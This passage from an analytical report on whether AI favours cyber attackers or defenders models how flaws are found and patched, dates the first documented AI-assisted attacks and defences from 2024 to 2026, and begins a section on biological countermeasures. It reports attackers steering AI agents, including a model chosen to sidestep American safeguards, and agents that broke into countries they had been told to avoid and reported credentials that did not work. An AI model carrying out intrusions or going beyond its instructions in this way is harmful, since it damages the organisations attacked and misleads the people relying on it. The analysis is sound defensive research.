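zero-days. Take a program with ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. For this reason, Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by looking for flaws. But once defenders have found most of the flaws, the attacker can find few that they don't already know about.

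Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern for ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line, and the invader can concentrate on one of them. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

Attackers gain first and defenders gain later only if defenders can eventually cover everything. That may be impossible in missile defence because interceptors interfere with each other. If each interceptor stops its missile four times in five, an average of two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred, so more investment on both sides only helps the attacker.

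Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching for software flaws ambiguous, although people often cite their paper for the claim that AI will help attackers first. Attackers and defenders might find the same flaws more often when both use AI tools than when people do the searching, which would help defenders. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

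### When found flaws go unfixed

In that model a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. A small extension, meant only as an illustration, drops this assumption. Let each side find each flaw with probability $p$, independently of the other, and let defenders fix and install a share $r$ of what they find. (Here $r$ is a share, not the delay it stood for earlier.) Defenders then close any given flaw with probability $pr$, and attackers are left with

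$$N \cdot p \cdot (1 - p\,r).$$

For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives the following numbers of flaws that attackers can use:

| Share of flaws each side finds | $r$ = 1 | $r$ = 0.8 | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| 25% | 188 | 200 | 219 | 238 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 375 | 450 |
| 75% | 188 | 300 | 469 | 638 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 500 | 800 |

The number peaks when $p = 1/(2r)$. If defenders fix everything they find, it peaks at $p = 50\%$ and then falls to zero. If they fix 80%, it peaks at about 313 and falls only to 200. If they fix half or less, better searching never reduces it. In Verizon's 2025 data, defenders fixed about half of the flaws in firewalls and similar devices.

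Even a number that falls can end up higher than it started. With $r$ at 0.8, attackers have 92 usable flaws when each side finds a tenth of them and 200 when each side finds them all. If both sides start by finding a share $p_0$, the final number is lower than the starting one only when

$$r > \frac{1}{1+p_0}.$$

If each side now finds 10% of the flaws, defenders must write and install fixes for more than 91% of the flaws they find to end up better off. If each side finds 1%, defenders must do this for more than 99%.

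The share $r$ may also fall as discovery speeds up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) warns of a "discovery boom", in which AI uncovers years of accumulated flaws faster than anyone can deal with them. Suppose defenders can close only 100 of the 1,000 flaws, however many they find. Attackers then have 90 usable flaws if each side finds 10% of the total, 450 if each finds half, and 900 if each finds them all. This illustration treats all flaws alike, but real defenders would do better by closing the most dangerous ones first.

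A head start gives the two sides different values of $p$. If defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, and $r$ is 0.8, attackers can use 28 of them. Once attackers also find 90%, they can use 252, unless defenders have used the time to install more of their fixes.

### Whether the flaws run out

Holley's optimism depends on the number of flaws being finite. By the count in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Mythos Preview found twelve times as many flaws in Firefox as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier scan. The two searches may have covered different code or used different amounts of computing, but so far the number of flaws found isn't falling. Somewhat more encouragingly, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, so Mythos didn't seem to be finding a new kind of flaw.

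Lohn writes that the supply of flaws in the world's software is probably not infinite, but that people have been discovering them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. For a single program, the overlap between searches would give better evidence of how many flaws there are. If two independent searches find $a$ and $b$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the total is roughly $ab/m$. If each search finds 100 flaws, having 50 in common suggests a total of about 200, while having only one in common suggests 10,000. Similar AI models probably find similar flaws, so their searches would overlap more than independent ones and the estimate would be too low.

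How much a weaker attacker can achieve also depends on the overlap between the weaknesses that each side finds. Lohn imagines a defender whose AI finds and deals with a million weaknesses while the attacker's finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If both sides draw at random from the same pool, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding one, even when the defender has found 99.9% of the pool. But if the defender's AI finds everything that the attacker's does, the attacker is left with no weakness to exploit.

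In the illustration, complete overlap leaves attackers with $N p(1-r)$ flaws. If $r$ is 0.8 and each side finds half the flaws, attackers have 100 instead of 300. If each side finds all of them, attackers still have 200. Overlap can therefore make the transition less dangerous, but it doesn't help with flaws that defenders know about and haven't fixed.

Attackers often need several flaws at once, which helps defenders. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four Windows zero-days, and IAPS reports that Mythos combined four flaws to break through a browser's defences and then those of the operating system. If an attack needs four particular kinds of flaw, and an attacker has a 50% chance of having each one, the attacker will have all four only about 6% of the time.

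### New code, rewrites and proofs

AI also adds flaws when it writes software. Lohn expects defenders to have more code to protect, some of it harder for people to understand. He wrote in 2025 that AI might be adding more vulnerabilities than it removed. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce bugs per line, but take no position on whether the growth in code will outweigh that. For example, if AI halved the flaws per line but tripled the amount of code written, the number of new flaws would rise by 50%.

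If $a$ new flaws appear each year and defenders close a share $q$ of those present, the number of flaws in use settles at $a/q$. With 100 new flaws a year and 10% closed, it settles at 1,000. If AI triples new flaws to 300 a year but defenders close 60%, it settles at 500. The number of flaws in use can therefore fall even though AI writes more flawed code, as long as defenders increase the share they close by a larger factor than new flaws increase.

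Finding a flaw before release is much better than finding it afterwards, because no customer has to install a patch. For flaws found before release, $r$ is close to 1, and a company that has AI check its new code is in nearly the situation Garfinkel and Dafoe described. Murphy and Stone expect these checks to eventually shift the balance substantially towards defence, but they think the gain is small for now because most of the code in use was written before such checks existed.

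Rewriting old code can remove many flaws without anyone finding them individually. Programs in languages such as C can read or write memory they shouldn't. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw of this kind in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. If 700 of a program's 1,000 flaws are memory errors, a rewrite that removes them all and adds no new flaws leaves 300. If each side finds every flaw and $r$ is 0.5, attackers can then use 150 flaws instead of 500.

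A rewrite can introduce new mistakes, and users still have to install it. The rewrite also leaves errors in a program's logic, such as accepting a certificate it should reject. According to daily.dev, Mythos Preview finds logic errors too, including some in widely used types of cryptographic software.

Machine-checked proofs can go further by showing that code does what a programmer or an AI has written down that it must do. A small checking program verifies every step. An AI system that usually gets the proof wrong is still useful, because the checker rejects its mistakes and the system can try again as freely as an attacker can. But a proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down, and it usually depends on the hardware working as described. Lohn thought in 2025 that large advances in provably secure design might need superhuman AI, though very many expert-level AI designers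 might also be enough. Such advances would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer ways to break in.

### Advantages beyond finding flaws

An attacker with a zero-day still has to get into a network, find something valuable and avoid being caught. Lohn considers how AI might change the advantages that each side has at these later stages as well as in the search for flaws. These are some of the main ones:

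| Existing advantage | Side it favours | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design and configure their own systems | Defence | Small organisations could get expert help and become as hard to attack as large ones |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defence | AI can read far more activity records than people can, but attackers may be able to fool it |
| Defenders can run powerful computers on site | Defence | An intruder has to use a small model or risk discovery by sending data out |
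| An attack takes time | Defence | Faster attacks give less warning, though one slow stage can still hold up the rest |
| One successful attack is enough | Offence | More attempts mean more break-ins unless each becomes less likely to succeed |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Offence | Better protection leaves fewer easy targets, but more software creates new ones |
| Defenders need more approvals | Offence | Attackers can adopt new tools while defenders are still buying them |
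| Many systems share the same code | Offence | A few AI coding tools could repeat one flaw everywhere, or vary their designs if told to |

Lohn doesn't add these up. On speed, he points out that an attacker who can prepare a cyberattack in days instead of months gains even if defenders have sped up more, because the attack could then support a military operation that would previously have ended before the attack was ready. But a defender can deliberately slow an intruder down, for instance by requiring a person to approve large file transfers.

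Two of the defensive advantages depend on money and staff. A large bank can collect records from every machine and pay people to investigate alarms all night. A small clinic has the same right to monitor its network but may have nobody to do it. Lohn suggests that because small organisations have less to defend, AI could eventually make them harder to attack than large ones.

### Organisations that fall behind

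Murphy and Stone are much less hopeful about small or badly run organisations, which they call "trailing-edge". These have old software, few security staff and slow procedures. To reach their result, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders respond to danger by investing more, but Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations won't do so until after a serious attack.

They give the credit-reporting company Equifax as an example. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US government warned Equifax, and staff spent a few days patching, but they missed an application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice until 30 July. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic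 patching and a complete list of the company's equipment.

AI could well have found the forgotten application, but Equifax already knew what was wrong with its procedures and had failed to act. Murphy and Stone expect tools for writing and reviewing code to spread fairly easily, because most companies use the same few programming languages. Tools that track equipment and monitor networks need much more work, since every company's systems are different. If attacks rise quickly across the economy, many organisations will also be competing to hire the same scarce specialists.

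Trailing-edge organisations gain from their suppliers' fixes only once those fixes reach them. After Heartbleed, the owners of some industrial equipment had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the embedded software, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. For equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists, $r$ is zero unless the owner replaces it or protects it in some other way.

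An average across defenders can hide that some become safer while others become less safe. Suppose that leading firms install fixes for 95% of the flaws found in their software and trailing firms for 30%. As attackers and defenders both go from finding 10% of 1,000 flaws to finding all of them, the number that attackers can use falls from about 90 to 50 at the leading firms and rises from 97 to 700 at the trailing firms. Google and Mozilla would then reach the safer equilibrium, but a hospital with old scanners would not.

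### Cryptography as a slow replacement

The gap between discovery and protection is even longer for encryption. If an AI system found a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind a widely used encryption method, it might also help defenders work out which other methods to trust. But they would still have to replace the broken method everywhere.

Owners can't replace a cryptographic algorithm by patching only their own machines, because the devices at both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Past replacements have taken more than 20 years. Researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that data hasn't changed, in 2005, and others carried one out in 2017. NIST, the US standards agency, has told users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030. NIST approved the encryption standard AES in 2001 but allowed people to encrypt with its predecessor,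 Triple DES, until the end of 2023.

The planned move to encryption that resists quantum computers is shorter but would still take about eleven years. NIST published its main standards for it in 2024 and urged organisations to start early, and the US government had set 2035 as its target for completing the switch. A five-month head start, such as the first Glasswing partners had, would cover about 4% of that time. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted messages and read them later, so if a clinic sends a medical record with an old method in 2034 and the patient wants it kept private for 20 years, that method has to hold until 2054.

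### The argument from history

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won. War deaths per capita have shown no long-run trend since 1400, although weapons have changed enormously. He suggests the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend itself, so whoever invents a weapon soon has a reason to invent protection against it. He thinks people who expect AI to be different have to show why.

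O’Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that war deaths don't measure the balance, because strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He also argues that an attacker with a temporary advantage can do permanent harm. He is writing about a conflict between humans and AI, but the point also applies to software. Equifax rebuilt its security division after its breach, but this did not recover the stolen records.

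The record for computer security is better evidence, but it shows the result after defenders responded. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. Attackers may have become much more capable while defenders kept losses tolerable by spending more and keeping dangerous equipment off the internet.

Tabarrok's explanation also fits states better than criminals. A country that develops a way to shut down power grids has its own grid to protect, but a ransomware gang has only a few computers and some money to protect, so it has no reason to invent a defence for hospitals.

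AI could differ from earlier technologies mainly because it replaces skilled labour. Cheap, fast computers helped attackers but didn't end the shortage of skilled intruders that has protected many organisations. If AI ends that shortage, the number of attacks could rise even if each one is no more likely to succeed. The speed of the change matters too. It took less than five months for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, whereas Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security and still hadn't finished when attackers got in.

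## Who adopted AI first: attacks and defences from 2024 to 2026

Nobody keeps a complete record of how people have used AI to attack or protect computers. Public evidence about attackers comes mostly from threat-intelligence reports, in which AI developers, cloud providers and security companies describe misuse they have detected, while evidence about defenders comes mostly from companies announcing their own tools. These sources are enough to roughly date the first operational uses, meaning uses against a real target or on a system that people depend on, rather than in contests or laboratory tests.

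### From drafting emails to running intrusions

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described how five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. The groups used them to translate documents, correct code, research targets and draft phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software. OpenAI closed their accounts and judged that its models gave them only a small advantage over ordinary tools. Google similarly reported in January 2025 that hackers were getting more done with its Gemini models, but that it had found no new kinds of attack.

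Attackers also adopted AI for malware early. In April 2024 the security company Proofpoint described an email campaign that used a script to install malware at German organisations. A language model had probably written the script, judging by its unusually thorough comments. By July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team had found malware that requested commands from a language model while running on a victim's machine.

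Anthropic then described two cases in which attackers used a model for much of the work of breaking in. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. In November Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion.

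Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check its account.

The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report on the misuse of AI, still described productivity gains for attackers in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Those gains can do a lot of damage, though, if they let unskilled people attack at scale. On Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses gives the example of a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Also in early 2026, the security company Cisco Talos discovered a Chinese-speaking crime group using AI-generated guidance to exploit vulnerable web servers. Talos thinks this guidance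 reduces the expertise attackers need once inside a system. These cases fit Murphy and Stone's warning that a shortage of skilled attackers would not protect badly defended organisations for much longer.

### A zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several criminals were planning to use it on many targets at once. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. This made it less dangerous than a flaw that requires no password. Google told the tool's maker, and may have stopped the attack before it began.

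Google inferred the use of AI largely from the script's style, including its many explanatory comments, textbook-like layout and invented severity score. Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues that this is the kind of flaw language models are good at spotting. The programmer had written an exception into the login check that defeated the check's purpose. Conventional tools tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and similar errors.

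Most of the misuse Google saw was more ordinary, with attackers using models mainly for research and troubleshooting. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations contained harmless AI-written code as camouflage, and one program checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places.

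### Reading patches without supervision

According to CyberInsider, Google's September 2026 edition described a criminal who had used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. Google had not yet seen anyone run a fully autonomous attack on real targets, but by November it had, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Google's analysts searched a server that an attacker had left exposed and found exploit_agent, a program that several language models operated together. It watched for patches to popular web applications, identified the flaw each patch fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit without human approval.

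The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't prove that the autonomous exploits obtained it, because the password-guessing scripts on the same server could have been used instead. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one label in the settings described the program as a "pilot". So there is good evidence that somebody had switched such a system on, but much weaker evidence of how well it worked.

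Other attackers adapted AI tools that security professionals had published for testing their own networks. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Markovic adds that such tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something fails. For now they work fast but leave traces that make them easier to detect. Google expects them to become stealthier.

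CyberScoop reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre thought that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

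In early October, Nathan Lambert remarked that little had visibly changed since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on about 28 August. According to the British agency's later account, the rise began in September, so something had probably changed by the time he wrote. That doesn't mean GLM-5.3 was the cause, and the attacker in the best-documented attack of September used a different model.

### PaperCut, hour by hour

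That attack was on PaperCut, a program that schools and companies run on their own servers to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that watches internet attacks through a network of decoy machines, has published a timeline of it:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time since the attacker began |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut announces two flaws | |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace | 0 |
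| 31 August, 18:40 | An exploit works on a real victim, in Australia | 3 h 55 min |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker controls that victim's whole network | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts, and agents break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds | 17 h 45 min |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers compromised | 32 h 27 min |
| 2 September, 15:46 | The last of at least 440 servers compromised | 49 h |

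GreyNoise could identify 395 organisations that owned the servers. They were in 48 countries, and nearly half were in education. A person, probably a Russian speaker, directed hundreds of AI agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software but used a DeepSeek model, so the safeguards on American models did not apply.

The attacker built the exploit in under four hours. Almost all of the time between the announcement and the first break-in had passed before that work started. Riley reports that security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the announcement. Defenders therefore knew by then how quickly this could happen. Other attackers had exploited the flaws before PaperCut announced them, but Riley doesn't link those attacks to AI.

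Owners had little time to patch their servers. In Verizon's 2024 data, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the affected systems. At the same steady rate, about 6% of servers would have had the patch when the full campaign started on the fifth day. The actual share may have been higher, since organisations probably patch a flaw faster when attackers are already using it.

Getting into a server was much easier than taking over the network behind it. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but took over the whole network at only 12 organisations, partly because it hadn't followed up on every break-in. The takeovers took between five and 144 minutes, and some used Windows flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched. A filter run by Cloudflare stopped the attack in at least one case.

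The agents also broke into servers in countries the attacker had told them to avoid. The attacker had listed 28 such countries, starting with Russia and China, but by GreyNoise's count, 20 of the compromised servers were in eight of them. If the attacker excluded those countries for fear of their police, each of these mistakes added to the risk of being caught. Simple calculations that assume an attacker can fail and retry without consequence therefore don't apply to every attacker.

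### Attempts and successes against PHP

The attacks on PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, are harder to interpret. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) says that AI discovered the two flaws. People who knew of them were supposed to keep them secret until their disclosure on 21 October, but Moses reports that an Amazon decoy recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. Amazon doesn't attribute the attempt to AI.

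The time-to-exploit depends on what one counts:

| Event | Date | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on an Amazon decoy | 17 October | −4 |
| The US cybersecurity agency lists the flaws as exploited | 26 October | 5 |
| First success against a GreyNoise decoy | 28 October | 7 |

Two days after the disclosure, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, quoted experts who had seen many attempts but no successful attacks. Most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had announced a successful attack but then retracted the claim. The experts were right at the time, but by 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, had reported 24 compromised firewalls and an intrusion that she linked to hackers in China.

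On the same day, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 209,276 attempts on its decoys and two successes, or roughly one per 100,000 attempts. Both successes came from a single address. The number of attempts alone would have made the attack look catastrophic to a defender, but waiting for a confirmed success would have meant a week less warning. AI adds to this confusion because, as Markovic notes, defenders now have to sort through large numbers of AI-written exploits that are wrongly claimed to work.

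### Defenders' agents

Google DeepMind and Project Zero developed Big Sleep, Google's best-known defensive agent, to search for unknown flaws. On 1 November 2024, Google announced the agent's first real-world find, a bug in SQLite that Google caught before release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Language models had already helped less directly by writing tests for Google's automated bug-hunting service. One of those tests exposed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that Google reported in September 2024.

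In a later case, attackers found a flaw before Big Sleep did. Google announced in July 2025 that its analysts had seen signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite but couldn't tell where it was. Big Sleep located it, and according to Secure Blink, this let Google stop the attack before it began. Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI to find the flaw. The case suggests that an AI defender can be useful even when attackers find a flaw first, if other evidence narrows the search.

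AI began repairing flaws early too. In January 2024 Google said that a Gemini model had written successful fixes for 15% of the bugs it was given from one set of automated tests. Even this low rate was useful because tests and human reviewers rejected the failed fixes. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, also looks for the cause of a flaw and checks that its repair doesn't break anything else. In six months it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and people reviewed every one before submission.

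OpenAI announced its own security agent, Aardvark, later that month. It reads new code as programmers add it, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated copy, and proposes patches. OpenAI said that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. Success at finding flaws that someone already knows about is easier to measure than success at finding unknown ones, and probably easier to achieve. Aardvark had also found at least ten flaws in real open-source software that received entries in the public CVE catalogue.

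Defenders have also automated the attacks they use to test security. In June 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. The system attacked real websites with permission, but it mostly looked for individual flaws and didn't take over whole networks.

Other tools are designed to recognise attacks. In April 2023, VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files, began using a language model to explain what a file's code does. By December 2024, Google was using another language model to filter email in Gmail, and said the model blocked 20% more spam.

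### Whether security teams do better

In a 2025 survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, 30% of respondents said their teams already used AI security tools, and 70% of those said the tools had made their team more effective. Speed and accuracy are better evidence of effectiveness than users' opinions, and Microsoft has measured both in randomised trials of its assistant Security Copilot. Experienced professionals who had the assistant worked 22% faster and were 7% more accurate, while novices were 26% faster and 44% more accurate.

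Those participants worked on test exercises. Bono, Grana and Xu, who also worked at Microsoft, examined live security teams in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024). Three months after adopting the assistant, teams took about 30% less time to resolve an incident. The study couldn't show that the assistant caused the improvement, because a team that buys new tools may be improving in other ways. The same problem affects IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations, in which heavy users of AI and automation contained breaches 80 days sooner and lost $1.9 million less on average.

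In *Building AI defenses at scale*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, claims a larger gain, with AI cutting the time its engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. This is the company's own figure for one task in one of the world's best-equipped security departments. We can't infer from it how many intrusions the engineers caught as a result, or how a water utility with one technician would do.

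None of these studies counts the break-ins that AI prevented, which would be the most useful figure. GreyNoise's *Threat Insights* adds that most public tests of AI's hacking skills focus on offence, so security teams have little evidence for choosing a model.

### What the public record leaves out

An AI company can monitor its own customers but not people who use another developer's model. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the spies used Claude. It would not have detected the PaperCut attacker this way, because that attacker used DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported growing evidence of AI in real attacks, relying largely on analyses by AI companies. As attackers move to open-weight models on their own machines, these companies will see a smaller share of attacks, so the number of reports could fall while attacks increase.

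Several of the most detailed cases became public through carelessness by attackers or their AI agents. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* traces an AI-assisted PaperCut campaign to machines that its operator had also left exposed. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, learned about another attacker when the AI agent opened its home directory to the internet. ARTEX agents included their working notes in requests they sent to Amazon's decoys. A competent spy agency would avoid most of these mistakes, so the record probably overstates how careless AI attackers are. Attackers may also have used an ability in secret long before its first recorded date.

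Security companies also profit from alarm. On the same day as its November report, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own AI defence product. This incentive is a reason to look for confirmation of such companies' claims. In the PaperCut case, GreyNoise and Blackpoint each described the attacker's workflow, but both sell security services too. AI companies also have a reason to play down misuse, because every report of it shows that a customer got past their safeguards.

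Better detection can look like more attacks. If attackers use AI in $N$ intrusions a month, investigators detect a share $d$ of these, and they recognise AI in a share $s$ of what they detect, the number of reports is

$$N \times d \times s.$$

Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 intrusions a month and investigators detect 10% of them. If investigators recognise the use of AI in a fifth of those, they report 20 cases. Once they learn what AI-written code looks like and recognise it half the time, they report 50, even though attackers have changed nothing. Better recognition probably explains some of the apparent surge in 2026. It less easily explains a jump in all zero-days, with or without AI. Markovic writes that Google counted 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But that is only one month, and Google had seen no large increase in new zero-days across January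 to August as a whole.

Fraud is even less well measured. Bengio and colleagues note that many AI-assisted scams have been documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or harmful they are.

### Comparing the dates

The table lists each side's earliest well-documented use of AI for each function, counting only language models and agents built on them.

| Function | Attackers | Defenders |
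|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraud | By February 2024: state-linked groups draft phishing text with OpenAI's models | By December 2024: Google filters Gmail with a language model |
| Malware | April 2024: Proofpoint finds a probably AI-written script that installs malware | April 2023: VirusTotal explains suspicious code |
| Unknown flaws | By May 2026: criminals build a zero-day exploit, probably with AI | October 2024: Big Sleep finds a flaw in SQLite |
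| Known flaws | By early 2026: a crime group exploits vulnerable web servers with AI guidance | January 2024: Google reports AI-written repairs |
| Whole intrusions | By August 2025: a criminal robs 17 organisations with Claude Code | June 2025: XBOW's system leads HackerOne's American ranking for authorised attacks |
| Detection and response | By May 2026: malware hides behind AI-written decoy code | April 2024: Microsoft releases Security Copilot to all customers |

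Defenders have the earlier date in every row except phishing, but the two dates for whole intrusions are too close to establish an order. XBOW's tests also covered less of an intrusion than the criminal's attack did. Attackers come first in phishing only if older kinds of machine learning are left out, because email providers had used those to filter messages for many years. Criminals had also used a cloned voice for fraud as early as 2019.

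The comparison is biased towards finding that defenders came first. Companies announce a new tool as soon as it does something impressive, whereas attackers hide theirs until somebody catches them. An attacker's date is therefore the latest at which the attacker could have started, and a defender's date may come well before most defenders have the tool. For example, the espionage group may have used Claude to exploit known flaws in September 2025, but Anthropic didn't identify the flaws. A bias of a few months would reverse the order for whole intrusions, but attackers would have to have hidden their use of AI for about two years to reverse it for known flaws.

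Attackers have had their most visible success with known flaws, partly because owners take so long to install patches. Defenders had working PaperCut exploits three days before the attacker started, but 395 organisations still lost control of a server. According to the dates in the table, defenders adopted AI first for known flaws, but the attacker got more out of it in the PaperCut campaign, judging by the number of organisations affected.

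Defenders also have a long lead in finding unknown flaws. Big Sleep's find came about 19 months before Google's report of the criminals' zero-day. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to ten months on cyber tasks, so a lack of good models can't explain all of the attackers' delay. Some attackers may have found zero-days with AI and kept quiet. Others may have preferred to work from patches, as Google's researchers suggest.

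## Biological countermeasures: fast design, slow testing and delivery

A software maker can often test a patch within hours of writing it, and most of the delay comes from getting people to install it. A medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test for use against a biological threat) first goes through a long period of testing, then faces a similar delay in reaching people. Scientists try a new vaccine on cells and animals. They then give it to a few dozen volunteers to check the dose and look for harm, then to hundreds, and finally to thousands to find out whether it protects them. The manufacturer has to learn to make large quantities of consistent quality. A regulator reviews the results, and health services deliver the doses.

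AI has made the most progress with design. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a system that designed proteins to stick to seven chosen targets, which they did 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier design methods. But if design takes a share $f$ of the total time, making it instantaneous saves at most $f$. Making it $k$ times faster saves

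$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

of the total. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If design takes 10% of the time, doing it ten times faster saves 9%, and no further improvement in design speed can save more than one additional percentage point.

### Moderna's 342 days

The genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 became public on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later.

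| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch for trials | 13 January – 7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Checking the batch and preparing the trial | 7 February – 16 March | 38 | 11% |
| Early human trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July – 30 November | 126 | 37% |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 November – 18 December | 18 | 5% |

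Pfizer and BioNTech received the first US authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Moderna received its authorisation on 18 December, and designing its vaccine instantly would have brought that forward by two days. Most people then waited months for a dose. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by about 25 May 2021, 500 days after the sequence was published, so a two-day saving would have been 0.4% of that time.

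The timeline in the table would be longer if Moderna had completed each step before starting the next. It ran animal tests alongside the first human trial, and the US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

Design took only two days because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. They still lack that kind of knowledge for HIV, despite having sought an effective vaccine since the 1980s. When nobody knows what a working vaccine would look like, $f$ is close to 1 and AI could save a great deal of time.

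The limit also assumes that AI makes design faster but no better. Suppose that a team tries one candidate after another, that each takes time $d$ to design and $t$ to test, and that each works with probability $s$. The expected time to a working product is

$$\frac{d+t}{s}.$$

If candidates are tried one after another, and each takes one month to design, eleven months to test and has a 25% chance of success, finding one that works takes 48 months on average. Instant design would cut this to 44 months, while doubling the chance of success would cut it to 24. An AI system that can predict which candidates will fail is therefore much more useful than one that only produces candidates faster.

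The drug rentosertib shows how long testing and approval still take when there is no emergency. Insilico Medicine used AI to find it as a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021. It announced the first patient dose in Phase 3, the large final trial, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, in which case design will have taken about a seventh of the total time.

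### Shortening the later stages

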